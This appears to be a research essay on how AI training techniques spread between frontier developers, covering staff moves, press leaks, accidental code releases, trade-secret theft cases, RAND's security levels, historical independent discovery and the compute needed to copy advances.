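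Too much else changed at Meta at the same time to settle the question. Meta put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of its AI work, recruited from other rivals too, and spent far more on data centres. DeepSeek had also published a description of the recipe in January 2025, so by mid-2025 o1's inventors were no longer the only people who could explain the basic idea behind it. They could still tell Meta how OpenAI had scaled the idea up and what it had tried since.

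The timing of a hire matters as much as who is hired. If Meta had hired the same researchers in the spring of 2024, before any of OpenAI's rivals had a reasoning model, it would have obtained a technique that OpenAI was still keeping secret. By mid-2025, Meta was paying mostly for their experience.

### How fast industrial secrets leaked before AI

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how long rivals took to learn about their new products and processes. On average, competitors knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year of its development.

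Mansfield found that information leaked in several ways. In some industries, staff moved between firms, and engineers talked through informal networks and at professional meetings. In other industries, suppliers and customers passed information on, or rivals studied patents and took products apart. Some firms made little effort at secrecy because they thought it was futile. Mansfield did not estimate the effect of each route in months, so his survey doesn't show how much longer secrets would have lasted if nobody had changed jobs.

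Frontier AI looks at least as leaky as the industries Mansfield studied, since the press knew of Q* long before o1's release and OpenAI's lead in the technique probably lasted a year at most. But Mansfield asked managers for their impressions of what rivals knew, and most of his firms made physical goods. Firms also need time to use what they learn, and a chemical company in 1985 might have understood a rival's plant within a year and still needed several more to build its own.

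In Mansfield's survey of manufacturers, new processes took longer to leak than new products, presumably because a firm can use a process without showing it to anyone. A method of training a model is a process in this sense, so its developer should have longer before it leaks. But the AI companies are concentrated in one small region, where the law forbids non-compete agreements, and they constantly hire from one another. Few of the manufacturers Mansfield surveyed are likely to have faced conditions so bad for secrecy.

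### Why a hire may bring less than it seems

The research credits for o1 list more than 160 people, so most of them must have known only part of the work well. A specialist who tuned the rewards may know little about the software that kept thousands of chips busy, and a rival needs both kinds of knowledge. Hiring several people at once helps, which is perhaps one reason Meta recruited in groups.

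Tacit knowledge also depends on the software and models a researcher works with. An engineer who can diagnose a failing run on one company's software has to learn the new employer's tools first, and a setting that worked with one base model may be wrong for another. DeepSeek set the clip range, a reinforcement learning setting, fifty times higher than the 0.2 in the usual textbook example, which suggests that a remembered number may be of little use without the model it belongs to.

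The new employer also needs enough compute to run experiments. EleutherAI had GPT-3's published settings, but it trained GPT-NeoX-20B with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and got a significantly weaker model. Hiring another expert would have done little to close that gap. Even a rich company has to wait for its experiments to finish, whoever leads them.

People who have worked on a secret project can also overrate it. Staff who believe their company already has the answer have less reason to read outside research, and they may keep ignoring it at their next job. A researcher convinced in 2024 that reasoning models needed elaborate search would have done a new employer more harm than good.

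The 2022 case studies gave an 80% probability that publication, replication and incremental research had done more to spread GPT-3-like models than theft or the other, less visible routes. Their best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 had brought forward the work of DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. They could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, OpenAI's paper and the excitement that followed it. Now that developers publish much less, a rival that wants the same information has more reason to hire the people who have it.

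## What leaks through talk, press reports, accidents and theft, and can it be stopped?

A company knows when a researcher leaves for a rival, but it may never hear about a careless remark at dinner or a copied document. Outsiders know even less, and most of the evidence comes from security experts' fears and the few incidents that reached the press or a court.

### What security experts fear most

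Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for their RAND study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who sent in their answers. The team listed 44 routes by which someone could obtain a developer's techniques without permission, and the experts judged which were feasible for attackers of different strengths. An earlier RAND study on protecting weights had described 38 of the routes. Five of the six new ones involve former employees, conversation, or somebody watching or listening.

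| Category of route | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Running hostile software on the developer's machines | 3 |
| Misusing real logins | 3 |
| Flaws in the system that controls access | 2 |
| Ways around that system, such as stray copies | 2 |
| Routes specific to AI | 5 |
| Human intelligence (people who talk, or whom someone pressures or plants) | 7 |
| Surveillance and access to networks | 9 |
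| Physical access to buildings and devices | 9 |
| Suppliers and outside software | 4 |

The number of routes in a category is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Workshop participants consistently put human intelligence first, a category that ranges from bribery to employees who say too much. The RAND team calls casual conversations, conference talks and social events a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address, though it doesn't rank careless talk above bribery or blackmail. The experts thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use several routes, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

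These are judgments, not counts of incidents. The team combined the experts' yes-or-no answers into scores from one to five. The study lists three participants as specialists in human-intelligence attacks and only one as an AI researcher, and a different panel might have worried about other things. Documented cases can't settle the matter either, because careless talk rarely leaves a record.

### Talk and press reports

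Buck gives a rare first-hand account of such talk. Researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer things that "seem like leaks of important proprietary information". He also hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and thinks some companies keep good track of rumours about their competitors. He gives no examples and may not be able to tell whether what he hears is accurate, but his account suggests that rivals can learn some things without bribery.

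Developers try to make their staff more careful. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a training scenario at OpenAI in which a friendly parent at a playground asks an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI also tells staff to wipe their whiteboards and not to wear its logo outside the office. Anthropic and Google have given employees similar warnings.

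Leaks to journalists reach every rival at once. The Q* reports of 2023 told rivals that a technique existed but gave few details. A September 2026 report in The Information may have revealed a little more. *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch story, says the report concerned the architectures of OpenAI's latest models, which make it harder to monitor a model through its chain of thought. If that second-hand description is right, competitors learned the direction of a design change but probably not how to make it. Khushi's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* describes the same report only as being about security concerns around Astra.

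### Two accidents at Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made close to 3,000 files public, according to Fortune (2026). One was a draft blog post that described an upcoming model, Mythos, as posing unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Competitors therefore knew about the model more than a week before Anthropic published its test results on 7 April. But the leak showed only that such a model existed, and it came too late to have shaped GPT-5.5.

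A few days later Anthropic leaked something more useful: the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, which connects a Claude model to a user's files and tools and manages the model's work. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a routine update included an internal debugging file, which led outsiders to the code. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic withdrew the update, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. They quickly worked out how the program operated and found signs of unannounced features. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked.

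RAND counts software that helps a finished model work better as a technique, so this leak exposed technique as well as a product. Rivals could study a complete implementation and try its ideas with their own models. But the reports mention no weights or training methods, and paying customers could already see much of what the program did. Nobody has measured whether any competing product improved as a result.

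The accident also shows that large techniques are not always safer from leaks than small ones. Nobody can memorise half a million lines of code, but a single packaging error released all of them in a form anyone could copy.

### Theft and attempted theft

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* says he took more than 500 files. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. These are tools for training models, and none of the published descriptions mention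 a method for training better models.

Ding founded a company in China in 2023. Mint reports that in November of that year he circulated a document stating that the company had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material and that nobody had shown any commercial use of it. But in January 2026 the jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In the Justice Department press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, prosecutors said the theft was for China's benefit.

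In August the judge threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the seven trade-secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

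No public evidence shows that the files helped any developer build a model. A company would have needed its own chips, engineers and time to use the files, and designs from 2022 and 2023 were becoming outdated by the time of the trial.

The more recent case at OpenAI is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026 the company found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. Reuters' *OpenAI employee arrested for planting hidden recording device in office* reports that someone installed the device around 28 September and that investigators could not read its encrypted data. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights or source code.

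According to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the complaint does not say what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings. His lawyer told the Wall Street Journal (article carried by Mint) that the allegations were "wholly out of character", and noted that he was not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. No rival is publicly known to have obtained anything. A recording of an executive meeting might reveal plans and test results, but would be unlikely to reveal a complete training method.

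One security consultant told the Journal that for every person caught, there are half a dozen more. He offered no evidence, and his firm sells threat assessments, but outsiders cannot make a better count. The public knows about Ding and Alfozan only because their employers noticed something.

### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for techniques, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker than the last. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also has all the protections in levels 1 and 2.

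| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Basic protection of logins and devices | Very small |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
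| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal secrecy categories; screening and monitoring of staff; no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Systems cut off from the internet; limits on travel, remote work and publishing | Changes how the company operates |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings; government-style vetting; no remote work | Severe |

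According to the study, a system at level 4 "can likely" stop most operations of the kind it is meant for. For level 5, the highest, the team claims only that someone could plausibly make that argument. The levels are minimum estimates based on expert opinion, not on tests at real companies.

RAND gives the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2, because it expects spies to go after the weights. Cost alone could justify the difference, since weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but researchers have to discuss techniques, write them down and use them on their own computers.

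### Splitting what people know

The central principle of RAND's framework is compartmentalization, dividing sensitive work so that each person knows only the part they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit. Level 3 adds a list of authorized people for each compartment, which computer systems enforce. At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, and at level 5 people in a highly sensitive compartment generally work in only that one.

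A simple calculation shows how much it can help to tell fewer people. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives m months among n people is 0.995 to the power n × m. Over ten months, that is 61% for ten people and 22% for 30. OpenAI credited more than 160 people with work on o1. If all of them had known the whole method, its chance of staying secret for ten months would have been about 0.03%.

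Suppose the method has three parts and 30 people are split into three teams of ten, where each team knows one part. Each part has a 39% chance of leaking within ten months, so the chance that all three leak is about 6%, compared with 78% if all 30 people knew the whole method. Adding two managers who know all three parts raises the 6% to about 15%. Splitting the method does not reduce the chance that at least one part leaks, which is still 78%.

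The example assumes that a part is of little use alone, which often isn't true. The idea that long training on checkable questions pays off is only part of the recipe for a reasoning model, but learning it would have made a rival start work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes strict separation particularly hard in this field.

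Companies already limit what each employee knows to some extent, but Buck thinks a technical employee still knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. AI tools may weaken these limits further, because an internal coding assistant with access to most of the company's code could show employees material from projects they have no permission to see. A company would therefore have to restrict its AI systems as well as its staff.

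### Where protection starts to slow research

According to the RAND team, the burden becomes noticeable at level 3. Staff can no longer use their own devices for research or move files freely, and they need permission to see work outside their compartment. Defence contractors and other security-conscious companies already work this way. At level 4, developers review what staff publish and post online, require them to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and allow remote work only from approved places. Level 5 may require some people to live on site.

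Level 5 would also shrink the pool of researchers, since it could limit access to people with security clearance from a single country. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. A developer that excluded foreign nationals would lose some of the people who find new techniques.

Whether a given level of security is worthwhile depends on how much progress leaks give rivals. Suppose a leader and its rival work at the same speed, and leaks give the rival an extra L months of progress a year. Security that stops every leak but slows the leader's research by a fraction s loses the leader 12 × s months of progress a year, so it protects the lead only if s is smaller than L ÷ 12. If leaks give the rival one extra month a year, the limit on the slowdown is about 8%, and if they give three months,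 it is 25%. Real security would stop only some leaks, which lowers the limit. Nobody has published good estimates of L or s, and the RAND team deliberately does not try to measure the value of a stolen technique.

The experts generally did not dispute that the threat was real or that strong protection was costly. They disagreed about whether the techniques were valuable enough to justify the disruption. They also disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as soundproofed rooms. Most participants with an intelligence background considered these essential against foreign states, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

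Secure buildings and vetting programmes for level 5 may take years to set up and may need government help, so a developer that starts only once it has a technique worth protecting at that level will probably be too late to protect it.

Secrecy can also hinder safety work. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit it had brought in to investigate a security incident. The three denied being the source of The Information's article about Astra and said their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

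OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said its investigation had found more than their letter described. Outsiders can't judge who is right, since OpenAI has not published its findings. But if staff can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators are allowed, they may avoid useful ones too.

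### Do developers have secrets worth keeping?

The ten quiet months before o1 are the best public evidence that a developer can keep a valuable technique to itself, even one whose central idea could be explained in a short conversation. OpenAI was looking for leaks at the time. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that the company had dismissed two people for alleged leaking, though it was not clear what they were accused of sharing.

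At the invented 0.5% risk per person, the secret would have been very unlikely to survive if everyone credited on o1 had known the whole method. Perhaps few of them did, as one of Reuters' sources suggested, or perhaps the real risk was much lower. The idea may also have got out without rivals being able to tell it from the false rumours about tree search, in which case those rumours protected OpenAI as much as its security did.

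Buck doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce". He points out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones although their developers have less compute and worse data. Looking back, he names only three technical secrets that mattered for safety:

- People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to divide compute between a model's size and its training data before Google DeepMind published the result.
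- OpenAI's staff, he thinks, learned long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains.
- OpenAI kept reinforcement learning with chain of thought to itself until it released o1.

All three are now largely public, and Buck suspects that companies have fewer secrets of this kind today.

A method that cuts the cost of training by a third would matter a great deal to a rival, but Buck would have no reason to put it on a list of secrets that mattered for safety. The small gap between frontier and open-weight models is also weaker evidence if, as he suspects, distillation explains much of it. No outsider can list the secrets that companies are still keeping, and Buck says he wishes he knew more about how developers train reasoning models.

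Closed companies would catch up with each other within three or four months if they had few valuable secrets, but also if they had many that leaked quickly, so the short lags between them don't show which is true. Moving from level 2 to level 3 could lengthen a developer's lead if leaks explain the short lags, but would only slow down its own research if there is little to leak.

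## How often do rivals reach the same technique independently?

Closed companies can catch up with each other in a few months through leaks, but rivals may also find the leader's technique independently, which security can't prevent. Sociologists and historians have collected cases of independent discovery for more than a century, mostly to learn whether someone else would have had an idea if its inventor had not. A developer with a secret also needs to know how soon a rival would find it.

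### Counting coincidences

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made separately. One was sunspots, which four men in Italy, Germany, Holland and England discovered in 1611, as *Simultaneous Invention* recounts. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

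The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Reasoning models may have met both conditions in late 2024, since base models had become stronger and o1 had drawn research directors' attention to the method.

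Merton had gone further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", so the ones that need explaining are those made only once. Part of his evidence was Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left many findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without access to his work. Cavendish is the closest parallel in this older literature to a company that keeps a technique private, though his case is more useful for judging whether secrets get rediscovered than how quickly.

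The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) that two or more teams had invented almost all significant new technologies independently and at nearly the same time. Often many inventors start work at once because a new demand has appeared or an obstacle has been removed. If batteries suddenly became much cheaper and longer-lasting, for example, many inventors would start making portable versions of devices that had needed a wall socket. Lemley also cited evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. That figure covers only patents worth suing over, and a defendant may have come up with the invention years after the patent holder.

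### Were they really the same invention?

In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson checked five of Lemley's examples and found that in none of them had rivals reached the invention at nearly the same time. They wrote that the rival to Thomas Edison's light bulb burned for only a few hours, while Edison's led to a lamp that lasted a hundred times longer. The Wright brothers applied for their aircraft patent in March 1903. Glenn Curtiss, whom Lemley had described as racing against them, first tried to enter the field in 1906, when he offered to sell them motors.

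A later IPWatchdog article made a similar point about James Watt's steam engine. Watt's opponents cited an earlier patent, but a court upheld his, so the law regarded the two as different inventions even though someone else had been working "along similar lines".

Patent courts ask whether two inventions are the same, but a developer's lead ends when a rival's version works about as well, even if it uses a method that no court would call the same. By that standard, a rival's short-lived bulb did not end Edison's lead. DeepSeek's mathematics model of February 2024 used reinforcement learning but fell far short of o1, so it did not end OpenAI's lead either.

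In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter looked for parallel efforts on about 190 historic inventions, which he took from a Wikipedia timeline covering 1800 to 1970 to avoid choosing convenient examples.

| Result | Inventions | Share of the 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Some parallel effort, including a workable description that nobody built | 105 | 55% |
| More than one success or near-success | 72 | 38% |

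The larger figure includes pairs that were far apart in time. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device like the transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own, and he probably never built one. Twenty-two years is a very long time in AI. The smaller figure is more relevant, but it also counts repeats without measuring the time between them.

Potter also found it hard to establish independence. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Potter generally accepted historians' judgments that two efforts were independent, so some of his pairs may involve undetected copying.

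### Ordinary ideas and important ones

Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries cannot show how often a typical idea occurs to two people, because they leave out ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would be scooped. Another study found that more than one team had worked on 2.9% of protein structures.

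The rate for patents was far lower. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who was first. There were 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 and roughly 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02%. Howells and Katznelson used this rarity as evidence against Lemley.

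Clancy thinks differences in the importance of ideas explain most of the disagreement. At a 2 to 3% chance of rediscovery per year, an idea dropped by its first finder would have a 54 to 67% chance of not being rediscovered for 20 years. At 10% a year, which he suggests as a possible rate for important ideas, that chance falls to 12%. The protein data support the idea that researchers crowd around promising targets, since the most popular group attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

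Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similarly uneven pattern in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted two papers as making the same discovery if each independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. Merton's model used a Poisson distribution, which assumes that chance alone determines how many people make each discovery. The actual distribution had a long tail, which suggests that a few discoveries are made by many more people than chance would produce.

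Clancy distinguishes ideas whose importance is obvious beforehand from ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. Every developer wants to train models more cheaply, so several are likely to find similar solutions. An odd trick that seems pointless until someone tries it at full scale may stay private much longer. Long training on checkable answers was in between, because better reasoning was a popular goal but few people seem to have expected such a simple method to achieve it.

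Secrecy can also reduce the common knowledge that makes independent discovery likely. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The topics of the two sides' papers grew further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. If AI developers continue to publish less, their research could diverge too, and each could keep some techniques private for longer. Staff who change employers would limit that effect by carrying ideas between companies, which wartime scientists could not easily do between enemy countries.

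### A simple model of the wait

Suppose a leader has just found a technique, and k rivals are each looking for it. Each rival has the same small chance of finding it in any short period, at an average rate of λ discoveries per month, so a rival working alone would need 1/λ months on average. The chance that this rival has still not found it after t months is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. For the leader still to be alone, all k rivals must have failed, so we multiply their chances together:

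**chance that the lead lasts longer than t months = e^(−kλt)**

**average wait for the first rival = 1 ÷ (kλ)**

If three rivals would each need 12 months on average to find the technique, the leader would be alone for an average of 4 months. The chance that its lead lasts more than a year is e^(−3), or about 5%. With one rival, the average lead would be 12 months, and the chance of a lead longer than a year would be 37%.

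These figures depend on assumptions that real companies often violate. Each row of the next table changes one of those assumptions, using invented numbers. Every row has three rivals, each of which would need 12 months on average to find the technique if it were looking.

| Assumption | Average wait for the first rival | Chance that the lead lasts over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 4 months | 5% |
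| After finding the idea, a rival needs 2 months to make it work | 6 months | 8% |
| The technique is equally likely to be easy for everyone (3 months each) or hard for everyone (21 months each) | 4 months | 9% |
| The rivals always succeed at the same moment | 12 months | 37% |
| Each rival has only a 50% chance of looking | No average, since perhaps nobody looks | 32% |
| Each rival has only a 20% chance of looking | No average, since perhaps nobody looks | 67% |

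Rivals who read the same papers and hire from the same universities are likely to get stuck on the same problems. If they are all waiting for the same missing ingredient, such as a better base model, three rivals may reach the technique little sooner than one would. In the extreme case where they always succeed together, the lead lasts 12 months on average, but then all of them catch up at once.

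In these examples, whether a rival is looking for the technique matters most. A rival may not be looking because it never thought of the idea, gave up after trying a weak version, or ranked it below a dozen others. Suppose a team tests one idea a month and the right one is fifteenth on its list. The team will take 15 months to test it, but an announcement by the leader could move it to the top of the list and cut the wait to one month. Rivals with similar lists would also reach the idea at similar times without any announcement, so a cluster of releases doesn't prove that they were reacting to the leader.

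The model also assumes that rivals' chances of finding the technique stay constant over time, so a leader that has been alone for six months can expect another four, just as it could on the first day. In practice, rivals learn from failed experiments, so their chances should improve with time. They could also get worse, if the lack of a match so far means that the obvious approaches don't work and the teams have moved on.

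### GPT-3 and o1

The best estimate of how long independent rediscovery takes in AI comes from Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. The scaling laws behind GPT-3 predict how a language model improves as developers add computing power, data and weights. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor those laws, another developer would have needed six months to discover either the laws or GPT-3's capabilities, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

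Cottier's estimate fits the simple model surprisingly well, but the agreement is weak evidence for the model because his range describes his own uncertainty about a single event and he did not derive it from a waiting-time model. If two rivals would each need 12 months on average, as DeepMind and Google might have in 2020, the average wait until the first one succeeds is six months, with a 90% range from about nine days to 18 months. The upper ends of the two ranges agree. Cottier's lower end of a month is more realistic, because nobody could train and test such a model in nine days.

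Cottier's six-month estimate is closer to a lead in technique than to a lead in capability. A rival could have found the scaling laws by training a series of smaller models, but would then still have had to build the large one. This is why the estimate can be shorter than the seven months DeepMind took to produce Gopher, even though DeepMind could read OpenAI's paper.

Cottier also estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have. If OpenAI had never published it, its lead in knowledge would have been about ten months, counted from when the paper could have been ready.

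Cottier found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed to build GPT-3-like models. Not knowing how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with scale, held them back. This is a real example of the model's attention problem. Cottier does not think independent discovery played a significant part in how GPT-3-like models spread, because OpenAI's publications reached the other developers first, so the six-month figure is hypothetical.

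No rival announced the technique behind o1 before OpenAI released the model, which provides another test. If OpenAI had the technique in November 2023 and three rivals were looking for it at the basic rate, the chance that none would find it in the next ten months is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. With five rivals, it would be under 2%. If each of three rivals had only a 50% chance of looking, it would be 37%. The lack of announcements therefore suggests that few rivals were seriously trying this method, even though several were working on reasoning in general. This evidence would be weaker if OpenAI found the technique later in that period, or if a rival found it and said nothing.

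Some independent discoveries are also missing from public records. Google DeepMind's published result on how to divide compute between model size and training data looked like a single discovery until outsiders learned that OpenAI and Anthropic already had it. The OpenAI and Anthropic results may count as one discovery, though, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in 2026, too soon after Anthropic's announcement for it to have helped OpenAI much. But this is weak evidence that the two companies used the same technique, because neither has published enough about its training to allow a comparison.

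### Telling independent discovery from a leak

An earlier publication is the clearest evidence of independence because its date is public, but it is evidence only for the part of the method it describes. For example, the GRPO paper shows that DeepSeek had its own algorithm before o1-preview, but DeepSeek could still have taken the idea of long training on checkable answers from OpenAI.

Timing can rule out copying if the rival finished sooner than any copier could have. The test works only if outsiders know when the leader's information first became available, and rumours can spread it long before an announcement. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office about the telephone hours apart on 14 February 1876, but one of Bell's biographers believed that Gray got the idea from rumours about Bell's plans, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew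 Existed*. There is a similar doubt about the results on fluid equations that OpenAI and two outside mathematicians published on the same day in September 2026.

A rival that gets the same result by a different method probably did not have the leader's recipe, though it may still have known that the result was possible. Similar results need a closer look, because a rival may have started from the product itself, as Hancock did with a sample of rubber. The equivalent for an AI developer is access to a released model. Outsiders cannot compare R1's method with o1's, so they have to rely on people who have seen both, such as OpenAI's Mark Chen.

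Shared mistakes and arbitrary choices are the best evidence of copying, because good solutions to the same problem tend to look alike, but two teams have no reason to make the same pointless choice. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival copied, then finds a feature in both systems. The numbers below are invented.

| Shared feature | Chance of seeing it if the rival copied | Chance of seeing it if it did not | Suspicion afterwards |
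|---|---|---|---|
| Something that most working solutions have | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| An odd setting with no technical reason | 60% | 5% | 92% |

The last column is the chance under copying divided by the sum of the two chances. Both o1 and R1-Zero had a habit of writing "wait", which belongs in the first row because this kind of training seems to produce it without any copying. An unexplained setting that matched the leader's unpublished value would belong in the second row, as would the same bug in both companies' code. The absence of shared mistakes is weaker evidence, since a careful copier would correct them.

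Hiring dates are useful only when compared with experiment dates. If a rival ran its first successful experiment before it hired anyone from the leader, those hires cannot have been the source. If the experiment came a month after such a hire, the hire is a plausible source, but the team might have been about to succeed anyway. Even a company that hired nobody from the leader may not have found the technique independently, because its researchers could have heard the idea from a former colleague.

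Most of these tests need internal records, which companies rarely show to outsiders. Structural biologists, by contrast, submit finished protein structures to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps them confidential until publication. These deposits allowed researchers to identify teams that had unknowingly worked on the same protein. If AI developers deposited dated test results with a trusted body in the same way, that body could measure true leads in capability directly. To tell whether a rival had rediscovered a technique or received it from someone, it would also need the developers' experiment logs and a list of who had joined and when.

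## Which advances are cheap to copy and which need matching compute?

A rival that discovers a technique, or learns it from someone else, still needs compute to use it, and using it can take far more compute than discovering it. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer ran on one machine with eight chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that they took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a modern transformer, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 85,000 times as much.

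### Six kinds of advance

| Advance | Cost of finding it | Cost of using it at full scale | Can a rival with less compute copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Years of research at OpenAI, much of it on dead ends | About $294,000 for R1's final runs, on a base model that cost about $6 million | Yes, if it has a strong base model |
| Efficient architectures | Months of a team's time for one of DeepSeek's designs | Lowers the bill, but usually needs a new pretraining run | Yes, though a small model may gain little |
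| Instruction tuning from human feedback | Probably less than for pretraining methods | About 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, plus the people who write and judge examples | Yes |
| Very large pretraining runs | Low, since the benefit of scale is public knowledge | Over $100 million | No |
| Large collections of training tasks for agents | Low for the idea | A large part of data budgets that run to billions of dollars | Partly, since it takes money and staff more than chips |
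| Inference at scale | Low for the idea | Grows with the number of users | For its own staff, but not for a mass market |

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers was far harder to discover than to use. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who thought a team that knew the idea behind o1 could replicate it in a few months without tens of thousands of top chips. He thought much of the saving came from knowing which dead ends to avoid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". He called this a temporary "crossover point", when several companies could make good reasoning models because nobody had yet spent much on the new kind of training.

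Amodei expected the crossover to end as companies spent more. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, also predicted that rivals would need longer to match each other. But the lag for open-weight models had not grown by the summer of 2026. They took about seven months to match GPT-5.2 Pro, about as long as they had taken to match o1.

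An efficient architecture lowers the cost of every model that uses it. While a model writes, it stores numbers about all the earlier words in the conversation so that it does not have to recompute them. Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks this store by about 93% and took a team several months and a lot of chip time to develop. DeepSeek released the design in May 2024 with its V2 model, so rivals could skip those months. But they could not easily add it to a finished model, because it shapes the network from the start of training.

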